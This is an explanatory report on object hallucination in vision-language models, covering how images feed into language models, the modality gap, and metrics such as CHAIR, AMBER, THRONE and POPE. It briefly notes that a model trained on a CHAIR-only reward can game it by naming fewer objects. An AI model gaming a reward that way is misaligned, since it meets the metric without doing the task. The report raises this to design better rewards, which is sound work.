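# Object hallucination in vision-language models and the role of image–text alignment

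## What is object hallucination, and how does a model join images to text?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Object hallucination, one of their most studied errors, occurs when the text states or implies that the image contains an object that isn't there. Researchers agree that the error is common, but disagree about how far the way a model joins images to language causes it, and about whether the model joins them too closely or too loosely.

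*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One captioning system described her as sitting on a bench while she talked, but the photograph contains no bench. The caption reads well, and a bench would suit the scene, so a reader without the picture has no reason to doubt it.

The same error turns up in answers to questions. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers yes when a user asks whether there is a cat in a picture of three birds. They call this a judgement hallucination, and errors like the bench example description hallucinations. The two need different measurements, and a metric called CHAIR measures hallucination in captions.

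A model can also make mistakes about objects that are in the image. In an example from *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the picture shows a green apple on a table. A model may describe the apple as red, which is a wrong attribute, or as floating in the air, which is a wrong relation. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "object hallucination" for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations alike. From here on, this report uses the term only for invented objects.

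Even the narrow definition leaves some cases unclear. When a model calls a cat a dog, *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the mistake as an attribute error, whereas Bai and colleagues would count it as a wrong category. On the narrow definition it is an object hallucination, because the text names a dog and there is no dog. LLaVA, an early open model, made an error that is harder to classify. It answered yes when asked whether a fridge held strawberry-flavoured yogurt, but the fridge held yogurt and strawberries as separate items. The model invented an object if strawberry-flavoured yogurt counts as its own kind of object, but only a flavour if it counts as yogurt with a particular attribute.

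Leaving out an object is a different failure from inventing one. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that a caption is a summary, and nobody expects it to list everything in view. The difference also matters for measurement, because a model can avoid inventing objects by naming fewer of them.

Blind and low-vision people are most at risk from object hallucination because they rely on descriptions that they cannot check against the image. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants used a prototype recogniser on everyday groceries and caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts.

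### From a photograph to a word

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which made this layout popular. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent model with the same layout, and its numbers help show how the system processes the example of the woman with the phone.

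Suppose the photograph is 448 by 448 pixels. The software cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 patches. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns these into 1,024 feature vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Each vector carries information about a patch and its surroundings.

The language model cannot use these vectors until the projector converts them into the kind that represents words. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix *W*, which turned a feature vector *z* into *h = Wz*. ZAYA1-VL-8B uses a small two-layer network that also merges each two-by-two block of patches, leaving 256 vectors. The projector's output vectors, called visual tokens, have the same dimension as word vectors but need not match the vector of any actual word.

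Meanwhile, the software splits the user's prompt ("Describe this photo") into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each. It then places the visual tokens and the word tokens in one sequence, and the language model processes both in the same way.

That machinery is mostly attention. In each layer, for each position in the sequence, the model scores every position it may read from. It turns these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to mix information from those positions into the current one. This is how information about the phone gets from the patches to the place where the next word will appear. Text normally uses causal attention, in which a position reads only from itself and earlier positions. Patches have no natural left-to-right order, so Shapourian and colleagues let all image positions read from one another.

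After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. For visual tokens *v*, a prompt *x* and an output of *n* words *y*, the probability of the whole text is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the words already written. (Strictly these are tokens, which may be parts of words.)

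The formula shows how a model can mention a bench that is not in the image. Once the caption reads "sitting on a", the next word depends on the image, the prompt and those three words. The formula does not fix how much each of them counts, and it has no step that checks whether a bench exists. If the text alone makes "bench" likely, and the visual tokens do not lower its probability enough, the model will write it. The probabilities a model assigns to words based on text alone are called its language prior.

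Other models connect images to text differently. DeepMind's Flamingo keeps image features out of the word sequence and feeds them to the language model through separate attention layers. BLIP-2 uses a set of learned queries to extract features from the image encoder. Some "native" models have no pretrained encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, projects raw pixels directly into the language model. Most hallucination experiments use models with a separate encoder and a projector or query module.

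### Three stages of training

The vision encoder usually comes first, and its training already involves text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, the ancestor of many encoders now in use, on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. The method is contrastive. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item, and training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs in a batch while lowering that of the *N² − N* wrong ones. With CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs, that makes over a billion wrong pairings at a time. For image vectors $x_i$ and caption vectors $y_i$, all scaled to length one, the image-to-text half of the loss is

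$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right answer. In effect, this is a matching game. A detail earns a reward only if it helps to tell one caption from another, and captions mostly mention the main objects. Liu, Xue and colleagues accordingly list backgrounds, counts and relations among the things that CLIP encoders capture badly.

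Projector training comes next. For LLaVA, the researchers froze the encoder and the language model and adjusted only the matrix *W*, using 595,000 captioned images, to raise the probability of each caption under the next-word formula. This objective rewards visual tokens that lead the language model to write the right words, whether or not those tokens resemble word vectors. The projector can be small even when the language model is huge. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) attached a frozen encoder to a frozen language model of 743 billion parameters by training a projector of about 50 million.

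Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests as well as to caption. LLaVA's developers used 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning, and this time they updated the language model along with the projector. GPT-4 wrote those examples from human captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. Liu, Xue and colleagues warn that text produced this way often mentions things that are not in the picture, so a model may learn to hallucinate from its training data. Developers have since moved toward training more of the system at once. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained the encoder, projector and language model together after the contrastive stage.

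### What "alignment" can mean

In this literature, "alignment" refers to the fit between images and text, not to human values. Authors use it, and looser words such as "coupling", for at least three things: how close image vectors lie to text vectors, how much training on paired images and text the model's parts have shared, and how the two inputs mix in attention.

Shu and colleagues add another sense of alignment, "behavioural alignment", which means that a model's answers are accurate and free of hallucination. This sense doesn't help identify the causes of hallucination, because it makes better alignment reduce hallucination by definition.

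Closeness of vectors has the longest record of measurement. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, took 5,000 images with captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. They averaged CLIP's image vectors, averaged its text vectors and measured the distance between the two averages:

$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \right\rVert$$

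Images and texts occupy separate regions of a space that CLIP's training was supposed to make common to both. This separation, called the modality gap, measured 0.82 on a scale where opposite points lie 2 apart. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) reports that the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.26 between an image and its own caption, lower than the 0.35 between two unrelated captions.

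CLIP works despite the gap because its loss depends only on relative closeness. Shifting every caption vector by the same amount changes all of a given image's scores equally, so the shift cancels out of the formula above. The cause of the gap is less settled. Liang and colleagues attribute it to both the random starting point of the two encoders and the loss. When they trained one model from an ordinary start, its gap went from 1.19 to 1.30; when they removed the gap beforehand, it grew back from 0.04 to 0.75. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) also found that a gap emerged from a gapless start, and takes this as evidence against the starting-point explanation. The two sets of results are compatible, since a gap can form without the usual starting point, even though that starting point made the final gap much larger in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

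The evidence doesn't show that a smaller gap between image and text vectors is generally better. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors and found that some classification tasks improved with a wider gap and others with a narrower one, mostly by less than a percentage point. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier studies that tried to narrow the gap after training and found that performance could suffer. However, these studies tested classification and similar tasks, and describing a bench that isn't in the image is a different kind of failure.

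"Modality gap" can also refer to a difference in performance rather than a distance between vectors. *TokenSwap* (2026) uses the term for the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace some of the words in a question.

How close image features are to text also depends on the layer and the measure, so calling them "too close" or "too far" means little without specifying both. In the 743-billion-parameter model of Lee and colleagues, the average image token and the average text token have a cosine similarity of only 0.02 when they enter the language model, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. Some of that rise may have little to do with images, since Liang and colleagues showed that the layers of deep networks tend to push all vectors into a narrow cone. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure, comparing visual tokens with word representations taken from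 the middle of real sentences. Across 15 models, an automated judge found 68 percent of the tokens interpretable this way, compared with 32 percent when they were matched to the language model's plain word vectors.

A single system can also fit some of the three senses but not others. In the model of Lee and colleagues, image and text tokens start out almost perpendicular, and the language model had no training on images. Yet attention mixes the two inputs fully, and the model clearly uses the pictures. It scored 56.8 percent with them and 42.3 percent without them on MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about images. In another case, Krojer and colleagues attached language models to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, and training only the projector was enough to produce captions. These captions were worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for encoders trained with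 text. But that score combines invented objects with missing detail and other faults, so we can't use it to determine which encoder leads to more hallucination.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap No More* that in a native model, which uses one shared vocabulary for all its inputs, the gap approaches zero as that vocabulary grows. They also prove that a model with a separate encoder keeps a gap above zero in every layer, though the gap may shrink with depth. Their experiments use DNA and text, so the result remains theoretical for photographs.

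These distinctions matter for the claim that coupling images to text raises hallucination. According to one version, the over-alignment hypothesis, pulling image features too close to text lets language statistics mask visual detail. Liu, Xue and colleagues instead blame features that match the text too poorly. Either explanation could be right about vectors and wrong about training or attention, so each sense of coupling needs its own experiment. To test closeness, researchers have to move the image vectors and leave the rest of the model unchanged. To test joint training, they have to compare models that differ only in their paired data or in which parts of the model that data updated. To test attention, they have to change the attention weights inside a trained model. A study that changes two of these at once may lower the hallucination rate, but it will not show which change was responsible.

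## How are invented objects counted in image descriptions?

The standard way to count invented objects in image descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires images whose contents people have listed, so researchers usually run it on MSCOCO. A program makes one list of objects from the caption and another from the human annotations, then counts the objects that appear only on the caption's list.

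To list the objects a caption mentions, the program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a table of synonyms for the 80 MSCOCO categories. "Player", for example, becomes "person". *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that without such a table, a caption that mentioned a dog would count as wrong if the human caption said "puppy". Two-word names need a separate rule, because otherwise the program would count "hot dog" as a dog. The program ignores words that match none of the 80 categories.

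The list of objects actually in an image combines the labels that MSCOCO's annotators attached when they outlined objects with the objects named in captions that people wrote for the same image, which go through the same word matching. The annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, so if only the labels were used, a real coffee table described as a "table" would be counted as a hallucination. If only the human captions were used, the same would happen to any object that nobody mentioned. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source raised the measured hallucination rates, mostly by counting real objects as hallucinations.

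Two ratios then summarise the comparison:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The *i* in CHAIR_i stands for instance and the *s* in CHAIR_s stands for sentence, because a caption in 2018 was a single sentence. Researchers now treat a whole paragraph as one caption. The caption about the woman on the bench mentions a person, a phone and a bench. One of these three objects is invented, so the caption has a CHAIR_i of one third and counts as one bad caption in CHAIR_s.

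Suppose a model writes three captions that mention 4, 5 and 3 objects, of which 1, 0 and 2 are absent from the images. Three of the 12 mentioned objects are invented, so CHAIR_i is 25 percent. Two of the three captions contain at least one invented object, so CHAIR_s is about 67 percent. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, instead calculates the ratio of invented objects for each caption and takes the mean, which is about 31 percent for these captions.

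### Scores in 2018 and now

Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning systems that predate today's large language models. On a standard MSCOCO test set, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of each system's captions contained an invented object. Many developers trained their systems directly for a high CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption resembles the ones people wrote. This training raised the share of captions with an invented object in three of the five systems tested with and without it, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in another. In the worst case, the share rose from 8.4 to 13.6 percent while the CIDEr score improved from 107.6 to 117.2.

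The example of the woman with the phone shows how both numbers can rise together. The caption with the invented bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while a correct caption that said only that a woman was talking on a cell phone scored 0.54. A caption can score well despite an invented object if it shares enough words with the human captions.

Adding CHAIR to CIDEr modestly improves its agreement with human ratings of captions. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate captions of 500 images from 1 to 5. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.28 with the ratings, and adding one minus CHAIR_s to it raised the correlation to 0.32.

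The usual protocol today draws 500 images from MSCOCO's 2014 validation set and asks the model to describe each one. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) lets the model write up to 512 tokens. *Look Carefully* (2026) uses the prompt "Please describe this image in detail," while *MLLM can see?* (2024) uses slightly different wording. Some teams also reuse an earlier paper's 500 images while others draw their own, so with these differences, scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

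| Model | Reported by | CHAIR_s (%) | CHAIR_i (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBT (lowest in 2018) | Rohrbach and colleagues | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| LRCN (highest in 2018) | Rohrbach and colleagues | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | *Attention Reallocation* | 30.0 | 8.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced* | 40.7 | 12.1 |
| Shikra | Xiao and colleagues | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Xiao and colleagues | 48.3 | 14.1 |
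| InstructBLIP | Xiao and colleagues | 50.9 | 13.2 |

The five newer models are open and date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers still use them to test remedies, but their scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 perform.

How newer models compare with older ones depends on whether invented objects are counted per description or per object mentioned. About half of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contain an invented object, nearly three times the share for the worst system of 2018. Per object mentioned, LLaVA-1.5 is only slightly worse than that system, and Qwen2-VL is better than both.

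### Why length matters

Much of this difference could come from length alone. If each object a model names has a probability *p* of being an invention, and the errors are independent, a caption that names *n* objects contains at least one invention with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each object named in a caption has an independent 5 percent chance of being invented, a caption that names 3 objects has a 14 percent chance of including at least one invented object, and a caption that names 12 has a 46 percent chance. Going from 3 objects to 12 therefore more than triples the expected CHAIR_s, the share of captions with at least one invented object, while the expected CHAIR_i, the share of named objects that are invented, stays at 5 percent.

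Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) found no obvious link between a system's average caption length and its hallucination rate, but the captions averaged about nine words. *THRONE* (Kaul, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that modern descriptions are about ten times as long as an MSCOCO caption.

Real errors aren't independent. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that one invented object can lead to another, as when a hallucinated cat led to a hallucinated chair. Clustered errors appear in fewer captions than the same number of scattered ones. The error rate per object also tends to rise as a description goes on, which is related to how the model divides its attention between the image and its own text. So the formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect but can't be used to correct a score.

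Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. They cut off the same responses at different points and scored what was left. As the responses got longer, more of them contained an invented object, but they also named more of the objects that were actually in the image.

### Why recall has to stand beside CHAIR

A model can lower both CHAIR scores by writing less. Kaul and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model names one object correctly in the whole test and otherwise writes "A natural scene". Its only object mention is correct, so it gets a perfect score.

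What CHAIR leaves out is recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. CHAIR_i already contains the other half of the picture, since it equals one minus precision, the share of mentioned objects that are real. A common way to combine the two is the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the images for the three example captions contain 15 objects in total. The captions name 9 of them correctly, so precision is 75 percent, recall is 60 percent and F1 is about 67 percent. A model that names just one real object per image has a CHAIR of zero, but its recall is 20 percent and its F1 is 33 percent. Most readers would prefer the first set of captions, or at least want to know about the difference.

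How much weight to give precision is a matter of judgement. Kaul and colleagues care more about inventions than omissions, so they use F0.5, a variant that favours precision. On the same example, it gives the first model 71 percent and the second 56 percent, a much smaller gap. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) also reports an F-score alongside CHAIR. A blind person who relies on descriptions might want precision to count for even more, but Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred coverage and others correctness.

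Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, wanted to train models with automatic metrics instead of human feedback as the reward. They warn that a model can exploit a reward based on CHAIR alone by naming fewer objects. They used an F1-style reward that measures both correctness and coverage, which cut InstructBLIP's hallucination on MSCOCO by up to 41 percent while preserving coverage.

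Reporting recall also makes comparisons between remedies fairer, because a drop in CHAIR alone could simply reflect shorter descriptions. The method in *Attention Reallocation* has a setting that trades hallucination against F1. With the setting chosen to keep Qwen2-VL's F1 about the same, the method reduced CHAIR_s from 30.0 to 21.0 percent and CHAIR_i from 8.9 to 5.9 percent.

### What word matching misses

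Measuring recall doesn't remove CHAIR's limit of 80 object categories, so a badly wrong description can still score as free of hallucinations. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, InstructBLIP described a photograph of a skier and added a snowboarder, a group of spectators, snow-covered trees and a chairlift that weren't there. MSCOCO has no category for trees or chairlifts, so neither counts as a hallucination under CHAIR. Words for people map to "person", which is already on the list of objects in the image because of the skier, so the invented crowd doesn't count either.

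Word matching also produces false alarms. Kaul and colleagues found that the synonym table maps the "seat" in "toilet seat" to "chair". In another case, a generated description of a fruit shop included the phrase "inviting for customers" about the display. CHAIR marked this as an invented person, although the description did not state that any customers were present.

AMBER's description task addresses the first problem by annotating 337 kinds of object, more than four times as many as MSCOCO. Wang and colleagues collected 1,004 images from MSCOCO's unannotated test set and a free photo library, and had annotators list everything visible, including backgrounds such as floors and carpets. The model gets the prompt "Describe this image." Standard language software then extracts the nouns from the description, and AMBER's program discards those that no annotator listed, such as "picture" and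 "side".

The benchmark uses the remaining objects to compute four numbers per response, then averages each one across responses. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are invented, as before. Cover is the share of annotated objects that the response mentions, or recall. Hal records whether the response contains any invented object, like CHAIR_s. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had marked in advance as likely to be imagined in that scene.

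Among the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR score, at 4.6 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for Qwen-VL. But 30.7 percent of GPT-4V's responses contained an invented object (the Hal score), compared with 23.6 percent of Qwen-VL's. The difference in Cover helps explain the reversal. GPT-4V made fewer errors per object it named, but it mentioned 67.1 percent of the annotated objects, while Qwen-VL mentioned only 49.4 percent. Ranking the two models by Hal alone would put them in the wrong order for most purposes.

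AMBER doesn't need a language model as a judge, which makes it cheap to run and repeatable, but it keeps some of the weaknesses of word matching. Wang and colleagues report that the software can mistake the colour orange for the fruit, and can count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. The list is also limited to 337 objects, so if a model invents something else, the filter removes it and the error isn't counted.

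### Language models as readers and judges

Interpreting a caption with a language model can give more sensible results than using a table of synonyms, and several newer metrics take this approach. The model's task varies by metric.

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, use ChatGPT to list the visible things that a caption mentions, and do the same with the human reference captions. An object detector adds what it finds in the image. Hedged mentions cost nothing, so a caption that says "there may be a Frisbee" gets no penalty if there is none, and for "fork or knife" one of the two is enough. A second model turns each phrase into a vector, and a matching algorithm pairs the caption's objects with the reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Each object's score is the similarity within its pair, from 0 to 1, and the caption's score is that of its worst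 object:

$$\text{ALOHa} = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{caption objects}} \text{similarity}(c, \text{its match})$$

If the reference says "dog", then "wolf" is a smaller error than "potato". CHAIR has no such shades.

To compare the two metrics with human judgments, Petryk and colleagues had experts label the errors in 490 captions and used 400 of them as the test set. Among captions that contained an error, ALOHa found a wrong object in 20.3 percent and CHAIR in 6.7 percent. Both figures are low, partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric is designed to detect. In captions where someone had swapped one MSCOCO object for another, CHAIR found the swapped object in 79 percent of cases and ALOHa in 40 percent. When the swaps involved objects outside MSCOCO's categories, CHAIR found 14 percent and ALOHa 45 percent.

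ALOHa introduces new errors. In one example, it gave an invented electric guitar a high score because the reference mentioned an acoustic one. It also penalises a "purple shirt" when the reference shirt is white, so its score mixes wrong attributes with invented objects. The result also depends on the language model used to parse the captions. When Petryk and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Koala, an open model, the metric's average precision at spotting faulty captions fell from 48.6 to 38.7 percent, not far above the 36.9 percent they report for CHAIR. ChatGPT can also change or disappear without notice, which would make old scores impossible to reproduce.

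Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, built OpenCHAIR to cover the rare objects that closed lists miss. As Bai and colleagues explain in their survey, the images come from a text-to-image model, which makes it easy to obtain pictures of unusual things. A program extracts the objects from the caption, and a language model then labels each one real, hallucinated or uncertain. *AdaIAT* (2026), which uses 2,000 of these images, gives the score as

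$$C_O = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{hallucinated objects} + \text{real objects}}$$

The score leaves uncertain objects out of both the numerator and the denominator. If the judge finds 8 real objects, 1 invented and 3 uncertain, the score is 1 in 9, or 11 percent. If all three uncertain objects were counted as invented, it would be 4 in 12, or 33 percent, so a judge that marks many objects as uncertain can make a model look better than it is. Ben-Kish and colleagues report that OpenCHAIR is more accurate and more diverse than CHAIR. Synthetic images add a risk that photographs don't have, because an image generator can leave out things in its prompt or add things that aren't in it.

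THRONE, a benchmark by Kaul and colleagues, also uses a fixed list of objects but interprets the descriptions differently. The model being tested describes each of 5,000 MSCOCO images in detail. A language model given only the text then judges, for each of 80 categories, whether the description implies that the object is in the image, which makes 400,000 pairs of description and category. Because a single model's answers can be erratic, THRONE uses three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open language model, and three wordings of the question, and counts an answer only if all nine results agree. For most of the models tested, this rule excluded between 2 and 4 percent of the pairs.

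THRONE then computes precision and recall for each category and averages over categories, so that very common ones such as "person" don't dominate the result. By this measure, even the best of the 11 models invented about one in every five or six objects it mentioned. Most of these were true inventions rather than near misses. When people inspected 71 objects that THRONE had marked as wrong, 69 resembled nothing in the image closely enough to explain the mistake.

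People also checked the judgements behind 165 of the descriptions. Kaul and colleagues estimate from this that THRONE is wrong 4.3 percent of the time and CHAIR 8.8 percent. The sample concentrated on descriptions where the two disagreed, so they weighted the results to compensate. Many of THRONE's remaining errors come from a clash of definitions. MSCOCO files computer monitors under "tv", but a language model given the text "a computer monitor" will answer that it mentions no television. Kaul and colleagues chose not to add a special rule for this because they wanted to avoid hand-written rules. They also ran the test on Objects365, a dataset with a larger vocabulary, and the models ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90, excluding one outlier).

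MMHal-Bench gives its judge, GPT-4, the most freedom. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 96 open-ended questions about images, in eight types and twelve subject areas. Only one type asks for a full description. The others ask about things such as counts, attributes and positions, so the overall score covers much more than invented objects. The version of GPT-4 available at the time couldn't see images, so it rated each answer using the names of the objects in the picture and a human-written reference answer.

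GPT-4's judgments of whether an answer contained a hallucination matched people's in 94 percent of cases, for responses from two models. That is good agreement, but GPT-4 does not see the image, so it will have trouble judging any true detail that the reference answer omits. The benchmark also has few questions, and Sun, Shen and colleagues chose ones that made a particular version of LLaVA hallucinate, which makes the test harder for models with similar weaknesses. They acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, which is the recall problem again, and a better judge does not solve it. They recommend also using a second benchmark that rates general quality.

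### Checking captions without human labels

All of these metrics depend on some text or list that stands in for the image. More recent work checks the caption's objects against the image itself. *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) does this for long captions, using tools that locate named objects. The method needs no human annotation, and the paper reports that it agrees better with human judgements than earlier measures do.

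Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, spell out how such a check can work. A language model extracts the object names from a caption, three detectors look for each object, and a formula combines their confidence scores into a probability that the object is there:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.73 + 2.67\,d_1 + 1.61\,d_2 + 2.27\,d_3$$

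where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the confidences of YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP. If all three report 0.5, the probability is about 82 percent. If all three report zero, it is still about 15 percent, which allows for objects that every detector misses. The price of doing without annotators is that the detectors' mistakes become part of the hallucination rate. A small or half-hidden object that a model describes correctly may count against it.

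The same team had LLaVA-1.5 write 500 descriptions, then showed it each image again and asked whether each object it had mentioned was there. In about 10 percent of cases it answered no, contradicting its own description, and the detectors usually agreed with the answer rather than the description. A yes-or-no test would therefore have missed many of the invented objects that a count of objects in the captions picks up.

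## How do yes-or-no questions measure object hallucination?

In a yes-or-no test, researchers ask the model whether a named object is in the image. They can score the answers without a synonym table or judge, and they can ask about objects that the model would not have mentioned by itself. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation).

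One benchmark uses 500 images from MSCOCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects. Each image has six questions written from a single template, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three ask about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so the correct answer is yes half the time. A program then checks each reply for "yes" or "no".

The test's difficulty depends on which absent objects it asks about, and POPE has three versions that differ only in how those objects are chosen. Suppose a photograph shows a table laid with plates and cups. The random version uses any absent category, perhaps a giraffe. The popular version uses the three absent categories that are most common in the whole dataset, perhaps including a person or a car. The adversarial version uses the three absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the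 photograph, perhaps including a fork.

A model can reject the giraffe from a rough impression of the scene, but that helps less with a person, who could be in almost any photograph. With a fork, the plates make the wrong answer seem likely, and the model has to check the image to correct it. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models that Li, Du and colleagues tested, scored 88.7 percent on the random version, 81.4 percent on the popular one and 74.4 percent on the adversarial one. It recognised 93 to 94 percent of the present objects each time, so almost all of the drop came from the absent ones. It wrongly said yes to about 16 percent of the absent objects in the random version, 31 percent in the popular one and 45 percent in the adversarial one.

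Researchers still use POPE in much the same form. *CausalLens*, for example, runs it on images from MSCOCO and two other datasets, with 9,000 questions per dataset. POPE also works on images without human labels, because a segmentation tool can list the objects in them. But scores based on different labels aren't interchangeable. When Li, Du and colleagues replaced MSCOCO's labels with labels from such a tool, MiniGPT-4's F1 score on the adversarial version fell from 71.4 to 62.7 percent.

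### Scoring the answers

Suppose a test asks about 50 present and 50 absent objects, and a model says yes to 45 of the present ones and 15 of the absent ones. It says no to the other 35 absent objects, so its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80 percent. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are right, 45 out of 60, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of present objects to which it says yes, 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. F1 combines precision and recall as it does for captions, and is about 82 percent. The yes rate, the share of all answers that are yes, is 60 percent.

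| Model | Yes to present objects | Yes to absent objects | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| A more cautious model | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% | 87.5% | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| Always yes | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| A coin | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

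F1 favours models that tend to answer yes. A model that always answers yes doesn't use the image, but its F1 is 17 points higher than that of random guessing. The cautious model wrongly answers yes about a third as many absent objects as the example and has the same accuracy, yet its F1 is lower. This is a problem because Li, Du and colleagues chose F1 as POPE's main score.

For hallucination, the most direct number is the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects that the model says are there. Papers often leave it out, but when half of the objects are present, readers can work it out:

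$$\text{false-yes rate} = \text{yes rate} + 50\% - \text{accuracy}$$

For the example this gives 60 + 50 − 80 = 30 percent, which matches 15 out of 50.

Some real models answer yes to all or nearly all questions. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, which gave it exactly 50 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 66.7 percent. The original LLaVA answered yes to between 95 and 99 percent of questions, depending on the version. Bai and colleagues point to the instruction data as one cause, because most of it describes what is in an image and few examples call for the answer no.

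Some models lean toward yes and others toward no. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports POPE yes rates of 88 percent for one version of MiniGPT-4 and 20 percent for another version built on a different language model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found strong preferences for yes or no in current text-only models, and the direction varied by model.

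A yes rate near 50 percent doesn't show that a model sees well either, because random guessing would produce the same rate. And 50 percent isn't always the right target. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses a test with three absent objects for every present one, so a perfect model would say yes to 25 percent of the questions. A model that always said yes would have an accuracy of only 25 percent.

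Yan and colleagues also reworded POPE's questions so that the correct answer flipped. Qwen-VL's accuracy fell from 79 to 50 percent, and it answered yes to only 2 percent of the new questions. Across 20 versions of nine models, scores on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.36, while scores from repeated runs of the original test had a correlation of 0.9996. Some models may have trouble with negated questions, but a fixed preference for one answer would produce the same pattern.

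Li, Du and colleagues reported that POPE scores were stable when the questions were reworded. They gave the original LLaVA four phrasings with the same meaning, and its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent, while its CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 percent across four captioning prompts. But LLaVA answers yes to nearly every question, which keeps its F1 near 66.7 percent regardless of phrasing, so a model with more balanced answers would have been a better test.

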